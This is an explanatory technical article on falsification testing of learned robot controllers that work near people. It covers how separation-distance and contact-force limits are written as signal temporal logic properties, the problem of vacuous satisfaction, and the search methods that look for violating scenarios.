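# Simulation-based falsification testing of learned robot controllers near humans

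## What is falsification, and which safety limits does it test?

Falsification is a testing method in which a computer searches for conditions that make a system break a stated rule. For robots, the search usually takes place in simulation. The tester writes down a safety limit, for example that the arm must never touch a person while it is moving. A search program then runs the simulated robot many times, varying the surroundings and the behaviour of a simulated person, until the robot breaks the limit or the computing budget is used up. Engineers first used the method on car and aircraft controllers, and from about 2020 on industrial robots that share their workspace with people. It is also useful for controllers that learned their behaviour from data, because other ways of checking controllers work badly on them.

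### Learned policies

A conventional industrial robot follows a program, which an engineer can read to work out where the arm will go. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, notes in its *Technical Manual* that the robot's pattern of movement is predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. A learned policy is a controller that acquires its mapping from observations to robot actions through training, either on recorded data or by trial and error. One prominent kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe these models as growing rapidly in size and capability.

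An engineer can learn very little about how a VLA model will behave by reading its code. The code specifies how to multiply and add a great many numbers, which are set by training and determine the behaviour. No line corresponds to "slow down near a hand". Mathematicians can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network by analysing those numbers directly, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judge networks with millions or billions of them generally too large for this. Good behaviour in a familiar scene is also weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs as known weaknesses of such policies. The remaining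 option is to treat the controller as a black box, which means feeding it inputs and observing its outputs.

The system under test may be the policy alone, or the policy together with its sensors, the robot and its safety functions. A safety function, such as a monitored speed limit, is a part of the control system, built to a required reliability, that keeps the machine within a safety limit. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, stresses that safety belongs to the whole system, because components that each meet their specification can still interact to cause an accident. Conversely, a policy that is dangerous on its own may do no harm when a good speed limiter constrains it. A violation by the policy alone is therefore a different finding from a violation by the protected robot.

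### Two ways of protecting a hand

A robot arm and a worker might share a bin of mixed metal parts, working from opposite sides. A VLA model drives the arm, using a camera above the bin and an instruction such as "put the brackets in the tray". The worker occasionally reaches into the bin to take a part or free one that has jammed. The hand and the gripper are far apart for most of the shift, but the safety question is what should happen when they are close.

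Industry uses two main methods to protect people near robots. One is speed and separation monitoring (SSM), in which the robot slows or stops so that it does not reach a person while it is moving. A protective device, such as a laser scanner, detects the person approaching. In the simplest arrangement OSHA describes, the robot stops when someone enters the monitored area and resumes once everyone has left. In others, it slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops if they come nearer, or it moves away from them. The smallest gap that SSM allows, the protective separation distance, depends on how fast the robot and the person move, how quickly the system reacts, how far the robot travels while braking and how accurate the sensors are.

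Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact and keeps its force and pressure below limits for each region of the body. Some robots meet those limits by design, because they are too light or too slow to do harm. Others rely on control: torque sensors in the joints report to safety logic, which slows or stops the arm. The limits aim to avoid pain, and the guidance rules out contact with the face, temples and throat altogether. They also depend on whether the person can get away. In transient contact the body part is free to recoil from a brief impact, whereas in quasi-static contact something holds it in place, as when a robot pins a hand against a fixture. (OSHA's manual rests on standards from 2012 and 2016, which predate the 2025 editions.)

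The bin makes both methods awkward. Under SSM alone, the arm must stop nearly every time the worker reaches in, which is safe but slow. Under PFL, the arm may keep moving at reduced speed and brush against the hand, but the gripper can trap fingers against the bin's steel wall. Integrators commonly combine the two, so that the robot runs fast when it is alone and slows to a speed at which contact would be tolerable when somebody approaches.

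What counts as a failure in a falsification test depends on the safety method. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a run fails if the distance between the robot and the person falls below the permitted minimum while the arm is moving. Under power and force limiting (PFL), a run fails if a contact exceeds the force or pressure limit for the body part touched.

### The search problem

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, set the problem out with four ingredients: a simulation model M, a starting state s₀, a set B of possible worker behaviours, and a set U of unsafe states. The task is to find a behaviour b in B such that

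M(s₀, b) ∈ U

or in words, such that a simulation which starts in s₀ and plays out b ends in an unsafe state. The person testing chooses U. In an earlier study, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, defined it as every state in which the robot is moving and its distance to the worker is zero. That choice is simple and rather blunt, since it counts a slow brush against a sleeve as a violation and ignores a near miss at full speed.

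U is easy to state, but it is hard to know which behaviours lead into it because the set B is very large even for modest workflows. In the 2021 study, the worker carries parts between two stations and performs a sequence of six actions, each chosen from four options, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. A behaviour also depends on the worker's walking speed and on the two coordinates at which the worker sets the part down. Trying only five values for each of these three parameters brings the total to 512,000 behaviours.

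Corso and colleagues use a wider notion than worker behaviour. They speak of disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that an adversary could choose in order to make the system fail. A VLA model needs this wider notion, because it reacts to what it sees and to what someone has told it. In the bin-picking cell a tester can vary:

- the worker's movements: when the hand enters the bin, how fast, which part it goes for, whether the worker leans over or does things in the wrong order;
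- the wording of the instruction;
- the scene, including the heap of parts, the lighting, the position of the camera and any object that has no business being there;
- disturbances during the run, such as a part slipping from the gripper or a stop signal arriving late;
- the starting state, for instance whether the arm is already inside the bin and holding something.

A scenario is one setting of all the simulation parameters that the test varies, and a rollout is one complete run of the policy in that scenario. A scenario is a counterexample if its rollout breaks the safety limit.

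Under the formula, the worker's behaviour fully determines the outcome. Huck and colleagues explicitly assume that everything except the human reacts deterministically, arguing that industrial robots are usually pre-programmed and robust to outside influences. This is not true of a VLA model. If the model also draws its actions at random from a probability distribution, the same scenario can end safely in one run and badly in another. The tester must then fix the random numbers and record them as part of the scenario, or run each scenario several times.

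Falsification runs in a loop. A program generates a scenario, the simulator runs it, and a second program scores the result by how close it came to breaking the safety limit. An optimiser uses the score to choose the next scenario. The loop ends when it finds a violation or uses up its allotted time or runs, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*.

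### What falsification is not

Formal verification means proving that no possible behaviour leads to an unsafe state. Model checking, one of its main techniques, checks every possible execution of a model of the system and either confirms the safety property or produces a counterexample. A proof is far stronger than any result a search can give, but it requires a model simple enough to reason about. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety requirement holds, even when the requirement is simple. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) report that the verification tools of the day could not handle even a demonstration model of an automatic gearbox with 69 blocks and two continuous variables.

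The two approaches can be combined. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) uses a formal model of events to derive sequences that might be dangerous, then runs them in a simulator. In his thesis, Huck reports that this two-layer analysis did better overall than direct search, though direct search did better in some cases. Those experiments concerned conventional systems, for which a person can write down the relevant events and their order. Doing this for a learned policy is much harder.

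A benchmark measures average performance on a fixed set of tasks. Wan and colleagues explain that LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for manipulation, applies a true-or-false check to the final state. An arm that shoved the worker's hand aside and then put the bracket in the tray would pass this kind of check. *SafeManip* (2026) addresses this gap by scoring the whole rollout against safety rules, but it is still a benchmark and does not search for scenarios that break them. A benchmark estimates how often a policy fails on chosen tasks, whereas falsification searches the space of scenarios for any failure. A policy that scores 99 per cent on a benchmark can still have a counterexample, and finding one does not show how often such failures would happen. Corso and colleagues describe separate algorithms for estimating that probability.

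Random testing, the closest method to falsification, runs the same loop but picks each scenario at random, without using a score. Huck and colleagues compared the two in 2020 on a simulated robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, where a conventional robot moved parts from one side of a table to the other. They planted one flaw at a time: a scanner zone that was too narrow, a robot elbow that stuck out into a maintenance bay, or a missing piece of fence. A simulated worker then tried sequences of eight movements, with up to 200 sequences per test run and ten test runs per flaw. Random choice exposed the flaw in 14 of the 30 runs. Two versions of a guided search, which rewarded the simulated worker for getting close to a fast-moving robot, exposed it in 28 and 29. The trial was small, with only three flaws, and its human figure was crude, with arms represented only as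 a region within reach. Random choice still found the missing fence in eight of ten runs, so guidance seems to help mainly with hazards that take an unusual combination of movements to reveal.

### Finding a violation and finding none

A single rollout in which the moving arm touches the worker refutes the claim that this never happens, however many other rollouts are safe. The tester can replay that rollout to see what went wrong. One rollout is enough because the claim is that a bad event never happens. A single finite run cannot refute a claim that something good will eventually happen, such as the arm finishing emptying the bin, because the arm might have succeeded later.

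The counterexample refutes a claim about the simulated system. Whether it applies to the real cell depends on whether a person could move as the simulated worker did and whether the simulator models the physics correctly. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark that ran three policies on matched tasks in simulation and on a real arm, found the same kinds of unsafe behaviour in both but no association between the simulated and real violation rates (r = 0.09).

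A search that finds no failures does not by itself prove that a system is safe. In the 2020 trial, the designers had planted dangerous flaws in every cell, yet three of the sixty guided runs each used up its 200 sequences without finding any. Someone who saw only those three runs and did not know about the flaws might have passed the cell as safe. Huck and colleagues say that the method cannot guarantee safety, and Manganaris and colleagues say the same of falsification in general.

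Corso and colleagues take a slightly more permissive view. They say that confidence grows with further sampling, and that testers may deem a system safe if they have found no failure after adequately exploring the possible disturbances. Both positions are defensible, but the second depends on what counts as adequate. One can at least imagine counting through half a million worker behaviours, but it is much less clear what adequate exploration would mean for every heap of parts, every phrasing of an instruction and every path a hand might take.

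### Origins

The method comes partly from the engineering of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. In 2010, Abbas and colleagues published preliminary results on falsifying temporal-logic requirements (precise statements about how quantities behave over time). A year later, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a toolbox that searches models built in Simulink, a standard engineering package, for the runs that come closest to violating a requirement. The gearbox was a typical test subject. Abbas and colleagues, for example, looked for a 30-second throttle schedule that would push the car above 120 km/h and the engine above 4,500 revolutions per minute at the same time. By 2020 the method had reached industry. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, a collaboration between Volvo and Chalmers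 University, Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020) translated requirements that test engineers had written in Simulink into the logic that the search needs. Shi and colleagues later tested eight neural-network controllers on control problems that did not involve people.

Falsification also has roots in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Ritchie Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to look for likely failures of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Their unsafe event was the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Other researchers applied the technique to autonomous driving and, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), to flight management systems and large language models. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger brought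 it to collaborative robots in 2020. They reused the published algorithm but removed the reward for likely events, because they wanted to find hazards however improbable. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the simulated worker again learns to provoke dangerous situations. In his 2024 thesis, which collects this work, Huck recommends using the technique to supplement existing hazard analysis, not replace it.

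## How are distance and force limits turned into checkable properties?

An automated search can find violations only if a program can compute from the record of a rollout whether the robot broke a limit. Engineers therefore have to rewrite "keep a safe distance" and "do not crush a hand" as formulas over quantities that the simulator records at every time step, such as the gap between arm and person, the arm's speed and the force at each contact. Each formula should also give a number for how close the rollout came to the limit, because the search uses that number to choose what to simulate next.

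### Signal temporal logic

Engineers described human-robot work cells in logic before anyone used it to test learned policies. In *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues modelled the operator, the robot and the layout of the cell in TRIO, a language for statements such as "the robot always reaches its working pose three time units after leaving home". A solver then explored every way the task could unfold, including operator errors, and checked that no hazard had a risk score above a set threshold. The check is exhaustive only within the model, which divides time into discrete steps and needs a formula for every action of the robot. Nobody can write such formulas for a VLA model. The solver also shows only whether a property holds, not by what margin.

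Signal temporal logic (STL) works on recorded signals, so it needs no model of the policy. Its smallest statements have the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the set of measured quantities at one moment. For example, "the gap is at least half a metre" becomes gap − 0.5 ≥ 0. Larger statements combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with two time operators, G ("always") and F ("at some point"). Each time operator can be limited to a time window.

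Every STL statement has a robustness, written ρ, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the statement and negative if it violates it. One computes it from the inside out:

- for f(x) ≥ 0, ρ is simply f(x);
- for "not φ", ρ = −ρ(φ);
- for "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ);
- for "φ or ψ", ρ is the larger of the two;
- for "if φ then ψ", ρ is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ);
- for "always φ", ρ is the smallest value of ρ(φ) over the time window;
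- for "at some point φ", ρ is the largest.

"Always" takes the minimum because the condition must hold at every moment of the rollout. If the margin at four successive moments is 0.40, 0.10, −0.14 and 0.05 m, the rollout's robustness is −0.14 m. "If φ then ψ" takes a maximum because it is satisfied when either φ is false or ψ is true.

These are the standard rules, which Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published in 2010. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to finished recordings of VLA models. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) connects STL formulas to nine robot simulators and benchmarks. It uses a variant of the rules whose time windows extend backwards in time, so the score is available while the policy is still running.

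### The separation property

The reference document for both protection methods is ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It requires the protective separation distance only between people and hazardous parts that are moving. The formula for that distance is based on how much the gap can shrink before the arm stops.

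Suppose the person heads straight for the arm at speed v_h. The system needs a reaction time T_r before it starts to brake, and the arm then needs a stopping time T_s. The person keeps walking throughout and covers v_h(T_r + T_s). The arm, moving at v_r, covers v_r·T_r before it brakes and a further stopping distance S_s while braking. Two allowances come on top. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z is the error in the measured positions of person and robot. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, give the sum, with Z split into its two parts:

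S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

The specification sets the person's speed at 1.6 m/s if nobody measures it. If the arm in the bin-picking cell moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in 0.3 s at constant deceleration, its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s.

| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
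| Arm's stopping distance | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | given | 0.10 |
| Measurement error | given | 0.05 |
| Protective separation distance | sum | 1.04 |

More than half of the distance is there in case the person is walking. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), an article for practitioners, also identifies the person's movement and the stopping distance as the largest terms in practice.

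ISO's definition covers only moving parts, so a worker may lean on an arm that has stopped. The property needs an exception for this, which "if … then" supplies:

G( v_r > ε ⇒ S − S_p ≥ 0 )

Here S is the measured gap and ε is a small speed, say 0.01 m/s, because simulated joints rarely stop completely. If the gap shrinks to 0.90 m while the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, the robustness at that moment is 0.90 − 1.04 = −0.14 m. The rollout is then a counterexample, even if the arm has touched no one, because the arm is no longer certain to stop in time.

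S_p depends on the arm's speed, so one can solve the formula for the highest speed that a given gap allows. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) does this to plan faster paths around people. With the bin's numbers and the same braking force, its equation gives 0.84 m/s at a gap of 0.90 m. Below 0.31 m the arm may not move at all, because the two allowances and the person's movement during the reaction time already add up to that distance.

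Replacing S_p with a fixed distance makes the test easier to code, but it can cause both false alarms and missed violations. A fixed limit of 1.04 m would flag an arm moving at 0.25 m/s with a person's hand 0.90 m away, although that arm needs only 0.46 m of separation. A small fixed limit, such as the 10 cm threshold in HARP-Bench, a benchmark with simulated people, would pass an arm moving at 1.0 m/s with the hand 11 cm away, although the arm travels 25 cm before it stops. Huck's risk metric avoids this problem by weighing distance against the robot's speed. ISO allows a fixed value, but it is safe only if the integrator computes it for the robot's top speed and heaviest load, and the test will then report many violations that a speed-dependent limit would not.

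The inputs must also be consistent with one another. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate a separation distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a collaborative arm, leaving out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. They assume a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 0.05 m. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m, which would raise the result to 0.44 m. A search that used 0.236 m as the limit would miss every violation at a distance between 0.236 m and 0.44 m.

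### The contact property

Power and force limiting needs two limits for each region of the body, one for transient contact and one for quasi-static contact, in which the body part is trapped. For a body region b, with contact force F, the property is

G( b is in free contact ⇒ F ≤ F_transient(b) ) and G( b is trapped ⇒ F ≤ F_quasi-static(b) )

with a matching pair for pressure. In the bin, a gripper that knocks the back of the hand in mid-air falls under the first half, and a gripper that presses the fingers against the steel wall falls under the second. The checking program has to tell these apart, for instance by testing whether the hand touches the robot on one side and something fixed on the other.

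A simpler way is to use the contact's duration. ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. Mensah and Kress-Gazit use this in a property that needs no information about trapping. It requires the force to stay below 280 N at all times and to fall back within 0.5 s whenever it rises above 140 N. The two figures are the specification's limits for hands and fingers. They tested the property on recorded rollouts of two VLA models that turned on a stove and put a coffee pot on it, with no person in the scene. Of the successful rollouts, 42 of 49 by OpenVLA-OFT and 47 of 50 by π0.5 violated a plain 140 N limit, always while a gripper finger was pressing the stove button. Under the two-part property, the counts fell to 15 and 12. Most of those violations were long presses, and the rest were spikes above 280 N that lasted a single time step.

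### From force to speed

A force limit becomes a speed limit through a model of the collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation behind ISO/TS 15066. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. Momentum is conserved, so at the moment of greatest compression both masses move together at

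v* = v·m_R / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is ½·v²·m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H), and all of it is in the spring. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F_max:

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

ISO's derivation assumes a perfectly inelastic collision. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the two bodies separate and what happens afterwards cannot raise the peak.

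The guide *Cobot Safety* quotes the specification's spring constant for a hand as 75 N/mm, and the effective mass usually quoted from the same source is 0.6 kg. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half its moving mass plus its payload. If the bin arm has 18 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, m_R is 10 kg. The transient limit of 280 N then gives a v_max of 1.36 m/s, so an arm moving at 1.0 m/s could hit a free hand and stay within the limit, with a modelled peak force of 206 N.

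A hand against the wall of the bin cannot recoil, which in the model is equivalent to infinite mass, so the term 1/m_H disappears. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the permitted speed drops to 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues observe that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped contact but keeps the mass of a hand that is free to move, which would allow 0.68 m/s, about four times as fast. For a bin with steel walls, 0.16 m/s is the more sensible limit to test against.

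The estimate of the robot's mass can also be wrong. In experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues, the half-the-mass rule was often too cautious and, in certain arm positions, not cautious enough. A simulator holds the arm's full inertia and joint angles, so the tester can compute the effective mass in the exact direction of contact. When pressure is the binding limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so it is lower when the hand would meet a thin edge, such as that of a sheet-metal bracket gripped by one end.

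The tester can therefore check the contact property by reading the force out of the simulator or by checking the arm's speed just before impact. Checking the speed is often safer, given how poorly simulators compute brief contact forces. It also allows one formula for cells that combine the two protection methods:

G( v_r > ε ⇒ ( S ≥ S_p or v_r ≤ v_max ) )

### Where the force limits come from

The limits are based on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers supplied the method and further reference values. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the insurers' research institute, IFA, describes how those recommendations entered ISO/TS 15066. The Mainz study and the recommendations covered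 only slow, sustained contact. The specification allows at least twice the slow-contact limit for brief impacts, on the grounds that tissue tolerates short loads better.

Newer studies measure impacts directly. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested more than 100 people between 2015 and 2019, using a pendulum for impacts and a probe for pinching, and calculated limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places. According to a report from the accident insurers' association, DGUV (2019), the experimenters used probes of several shapes because earlier work had shown that the pain threshold depends on the size and shape of the contact area. Other studies in Zanella and colleagues' review distinguish the onset of pain from the most that people will tolerate, and report how results vary across people, whereas the specification gives a single number.

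ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the limits to change, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for integrating industrial robots, adopted them unchanged. Testers would benefit from storing the recorded forces and contact areas along with the verdicts, so they can rescore the same rollouts when the limits change.

### Properties that hold because nothing happened

A rollout satisfies the separation property if the arm never moves or nobody enters the cell, and it satisfies the contact property if no contact occurs, whatever the arm does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The "if" part of the property was never true, so the "then" part was never tested.

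Counting rollouts in which a policy never engages with the task can make it look much safer than it is. *MANIGUARD*, which runs policies on 200 household tasks under fixed safety rules, treats a policy as engaged once the arm touches an object that matters to the task. Three VLA models without any training on these tasks kept the rules in 78 to 83 per cent of rollouts but completed at most 1.8 per cent of the tasks. In between half and four fifths of their safe rollouts, they never touched a relevant object. They broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of engaged rollouts. After further training on safe demonstrations, the model π0 broke the rules in a smaller share of engaged rollouts, but its rate across all rollouts rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent because it engaged more often.

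*SafeManip*, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, deals with the problem by counting how many times each rule could have been violated. Its ten rules are written in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a relative of STL in which each basic statement is true or false at each step and "eventually" means "before the recording ends". One rule is that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp must remain stable until release. A small automaton checks each rule throughout the rollout. Such an automaton ordinarily stays in its failed state after the first violation, so *SafeManip* adds a recovery condition that restarts checking once it is met. It then divides the number of violations by the number of times the rule's "if" part, such as grasping an object, became true.

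The tests covered seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO and 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, another simulated benchmark, though not every policy was tested on both. On LIBERO, the more successful policies had fewer violations per opportunity (r = −0.99). In the kitchens they had more (r = 0.66), but with only five policies that could easily be chance. Longer kitchen tasks had about 0.075 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.03 for the shortest ones. This ratio is not a probability and can exceed one, as it did for the rule on contamination from raw food, because a single trigger can lead to several violations.

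None of the ten rules refers to a person, but the same counting works for rules that do. For the bin, a tester would count only the moments when the hand and the moving arm were both inside it. If that happened in only twelve of 10,000 rollouts, a search that found no violation is weak evidence that the controller follows the rule.

### Newtons and metres in one score

To check separation and contact force together, a tester joins the two properties with "and", and the robustness rule takes the smaller of their scores, even though the scores are in different units. A force 20 N over the limit scores −20, while a gap 0.14 m too short scores −0.14. The sign of the combined score still correctly shows whether a limit was violated, but its size is meaningless, and an optimiser guided by it will search for larger forces and ignore distance.

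The separation property has the same fault, though it is harder to see: its "if" part is in metres per second and its "then" part is in metres. If the arm moves at 0.05 m/s with the hand 0.20 m away, the required distance is 0.34 m, so the gap is again 0.14 m too short. But the rule for "if … then" takes the larger of 0.01 − 0.05 and 0.20 − 0.34, and returns −0.04, which is a speed. It is cleaner to compute the distance margin only while the arm is moving, and to record separately whether it ever moved.

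When a property combines distance and force, their different units are usually removed by dividing each quantity by its limit. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines a unitless force margin, 1 − F/F_max, and the equivalent for distance is S/S_p − 1. The gap of 0.90 m then scores −0.13, and a squeeze of 154 N on a trapped hand scores −0.10. An optimiser can compare these scores, but they do not rank the violations by harm, since the gap scores worse even though only the squeeze hurts.

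*SafeVLA-Bench*, by Fan and colleagues, also measures how severe each violation is. Each rule has a threshold and a second value that marks a severe violation, usually twice the threshold. The depth of a violation rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the severe value and stays at 1 beyond it. With a threshold of 200 N and a severe value of 400 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 250 N scores 0.25 and one of 500 N scores 1. Each rollout receives its highest score under any rule, and the average over all rollouts is the Violation Severity Index. Fan and colleagues note that equal scores under different rules do not mean equal harm. Every safe rollout also scores exactly 0, so a falsification search would need the raw robustness to distinguish a near miss from a run that stayed well within the limits.

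### Force limits in scenes without people

*SafeVLA-Bench* is the broadest application of STL to learned manipulation policies among these studies. It is a fixed benchmark and involves no search. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, then scored the recordings against eight families of rules, covering contact force, objects knocked out of place, tilting, slipping grasps, joint torque and self-collision. The fifteen LIBERO policies that completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks still broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 per cent of rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successful rollouts contained a violation. The policies ranked differently on success and safety. For example, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but was less safe.

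Two details affect how far these figures can be relied on. On LIBERO, the typical violation of a force limit lasted a single control step, and when Fan and colleagues counted only violations lasting two steps or more, the range for the fifteen policies fell from 18–28 to 10–22 per cent. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout by every policy broke a rule. Either the task as set cannot be done gently or the rule is too strict for it, and Fan and colleagues do not establish which.

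None of these scenes includes a person, and the force rules apply to the arm, the objects and the furniture. Fan and colleagues anchored the 200 N ceiling to the body-region limits in ISO/TS 15066, but they describe it as a simulator proxy, not a threshold for certification. If the ceiling were applied to a hand, a steady 180 N squeeze against the wall of the bin would pass, although the limit for a trapped hand is 140 N. The 206 N knock on a free hand would fail, although the limit there is 280 N. None of the eight families includes a signal for distance to a person, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

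## How does a search algorithm find a violation?

The falsification loop searches for a violation by minimising the robustness score across scenarios. It stops when a score falls below zero, which indicates a violation, or when it has run the maximum number of simulations.

Suppose that only two things vary in the bin-picking cell: when the worker's hand enters the bin, and how fast it moves. The heap of parts, the instruction and everything else stay the same. Each rollout's score is the smallest value of S − S_p, the gap minus the protective separation distance, while the arm is moving. A simple search that keeps its best scenario and tries changes to it might go like this, with invented numbers:

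| Run | Hand enters (s) | Hand speed (m/s) | Lowest margin (m) | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.42 | Tries a distant scenario |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.55 | Worse: returns to run 1 and delays the hand |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | Better: delays the hand further |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | Better: keeps the time, raises the speed |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.03 | Better: raises the speed again |
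| 6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | −0.06 | Stops with a counterexample |

The first five rollouts all satisfy the property, so a plain pass-or-fail verdict would have given the search nothing to work with.

A scenario with two variables hardly needs a search algorithm, since a grid of 20 values for each takes only 400 rollouts. A realistic hand path has many more variables. If the simulator draws a smooth curve through the hand's positions at ten moments, and each position has three coordinates, the scenario has 30 variables. Testing every combination of five values for each would take about 10²¹ rollouts.

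Prabhu and Savaliya, in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*, discuss how many of these moments, called control points, to use. If there are too few, the input cannot change fast enough to provoke some violations, but adding too many gives the optimiser too large a space to search. They let the input vary only during a window equal in length to the system's settling time, which is how long it needs to settle after a sudden change. The optimiser chooses when the window starts. For an 80-second simulation with a control point every two seconds and a settling time of 20 seconds, this cuts the number of points from 41 to 22. They also generate only inputs that make the "if" part of a requirement true. A tester of the bin cell could do something similar by sending the hand into the bin in every scenario, which would remove many of the vacuous passes.

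### Ways of choosing the next scenario

Random sampling ignores the scores and needs no tuning. All its rollouts can run at once on separate machines, and it works well when violations fill a sizable part of the search space. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between falsification tools, uses it as a baseline. The competition tests simulated systems such as gearboxes and aircraft, with no people near them. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement and normally up to 1,500 simulations per run.

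*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition requirement that a car's engine stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds. Random sampling broke it after 7.6 simulations on average, sooner than any of the seven guided tools in the same table. Another requirement caps the car's speed at 120 for the first 20 seconds, and random sampling found no violation in any of its ten runs. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows why this limit is hard to break by chance. Full throttle at the first three of seven control points, with no braking, takes the car to 119.6, while full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, so the violations lie in one corner of a ten-dimensional space. Of the 21 competition requirements the paper examines, random sampling broke 12 in every run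 and six in none.

Simulated annealing starts from a random scenario and makes small random changes. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. In the table above, run 2 scored 0.13 higher than run 1, so the search would accept a move from run 1 to run 2 with a probability of 52 per cent at T = 0.2 and 0.15 per cent at T = 0.02. Accepting higher scores early on lets the search escape a local minimum that contains no violation. Annealing suits fast rollouts, because it may need hundreds of them and each depends on the one before.

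Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios. In each generation it favours those with the lowest scores, combines pairs of them and mutates the results. A new scenario might inherit the heap of parts from one parent and the hand movement from the other. Because it can swap whole objects, this method can handle choices that have no natural order, such as which tool somebody left in the bin.

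Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each scenario so that it needs fewer rollouts. After some initial samples, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then simulates a scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is large, and refits the model. It suits problems where a rollout takes minutes and the scenario has a modest number of continuous variables. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that it relies on smoothness assumptions that complicated specifications can break. A learned policy can break them too. For example, if the hand arrives a tenth of a second later, the arm may go for a different bracket, and the score jumps. On the 120 speed limit, the competition's Bayesian optimiser found no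 violation in ten runs, although it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements for that car.

Tree search builds a scenario piece by piece. It simulates the first second or so, saves the state and tries several continuations from there, such as the hand reaching left, reaching right or waiting. It explores promising branches more often and occasionally revisits neglected ones. Rollouts that begin the same way share that part of the simulation. The method suits failures that require a particular sequence of steps, and Huck and colleagues used it on sequences of worker actions. It needs a simulator that can save and restore its full state, along with any memory the policy keeps of earlier images.

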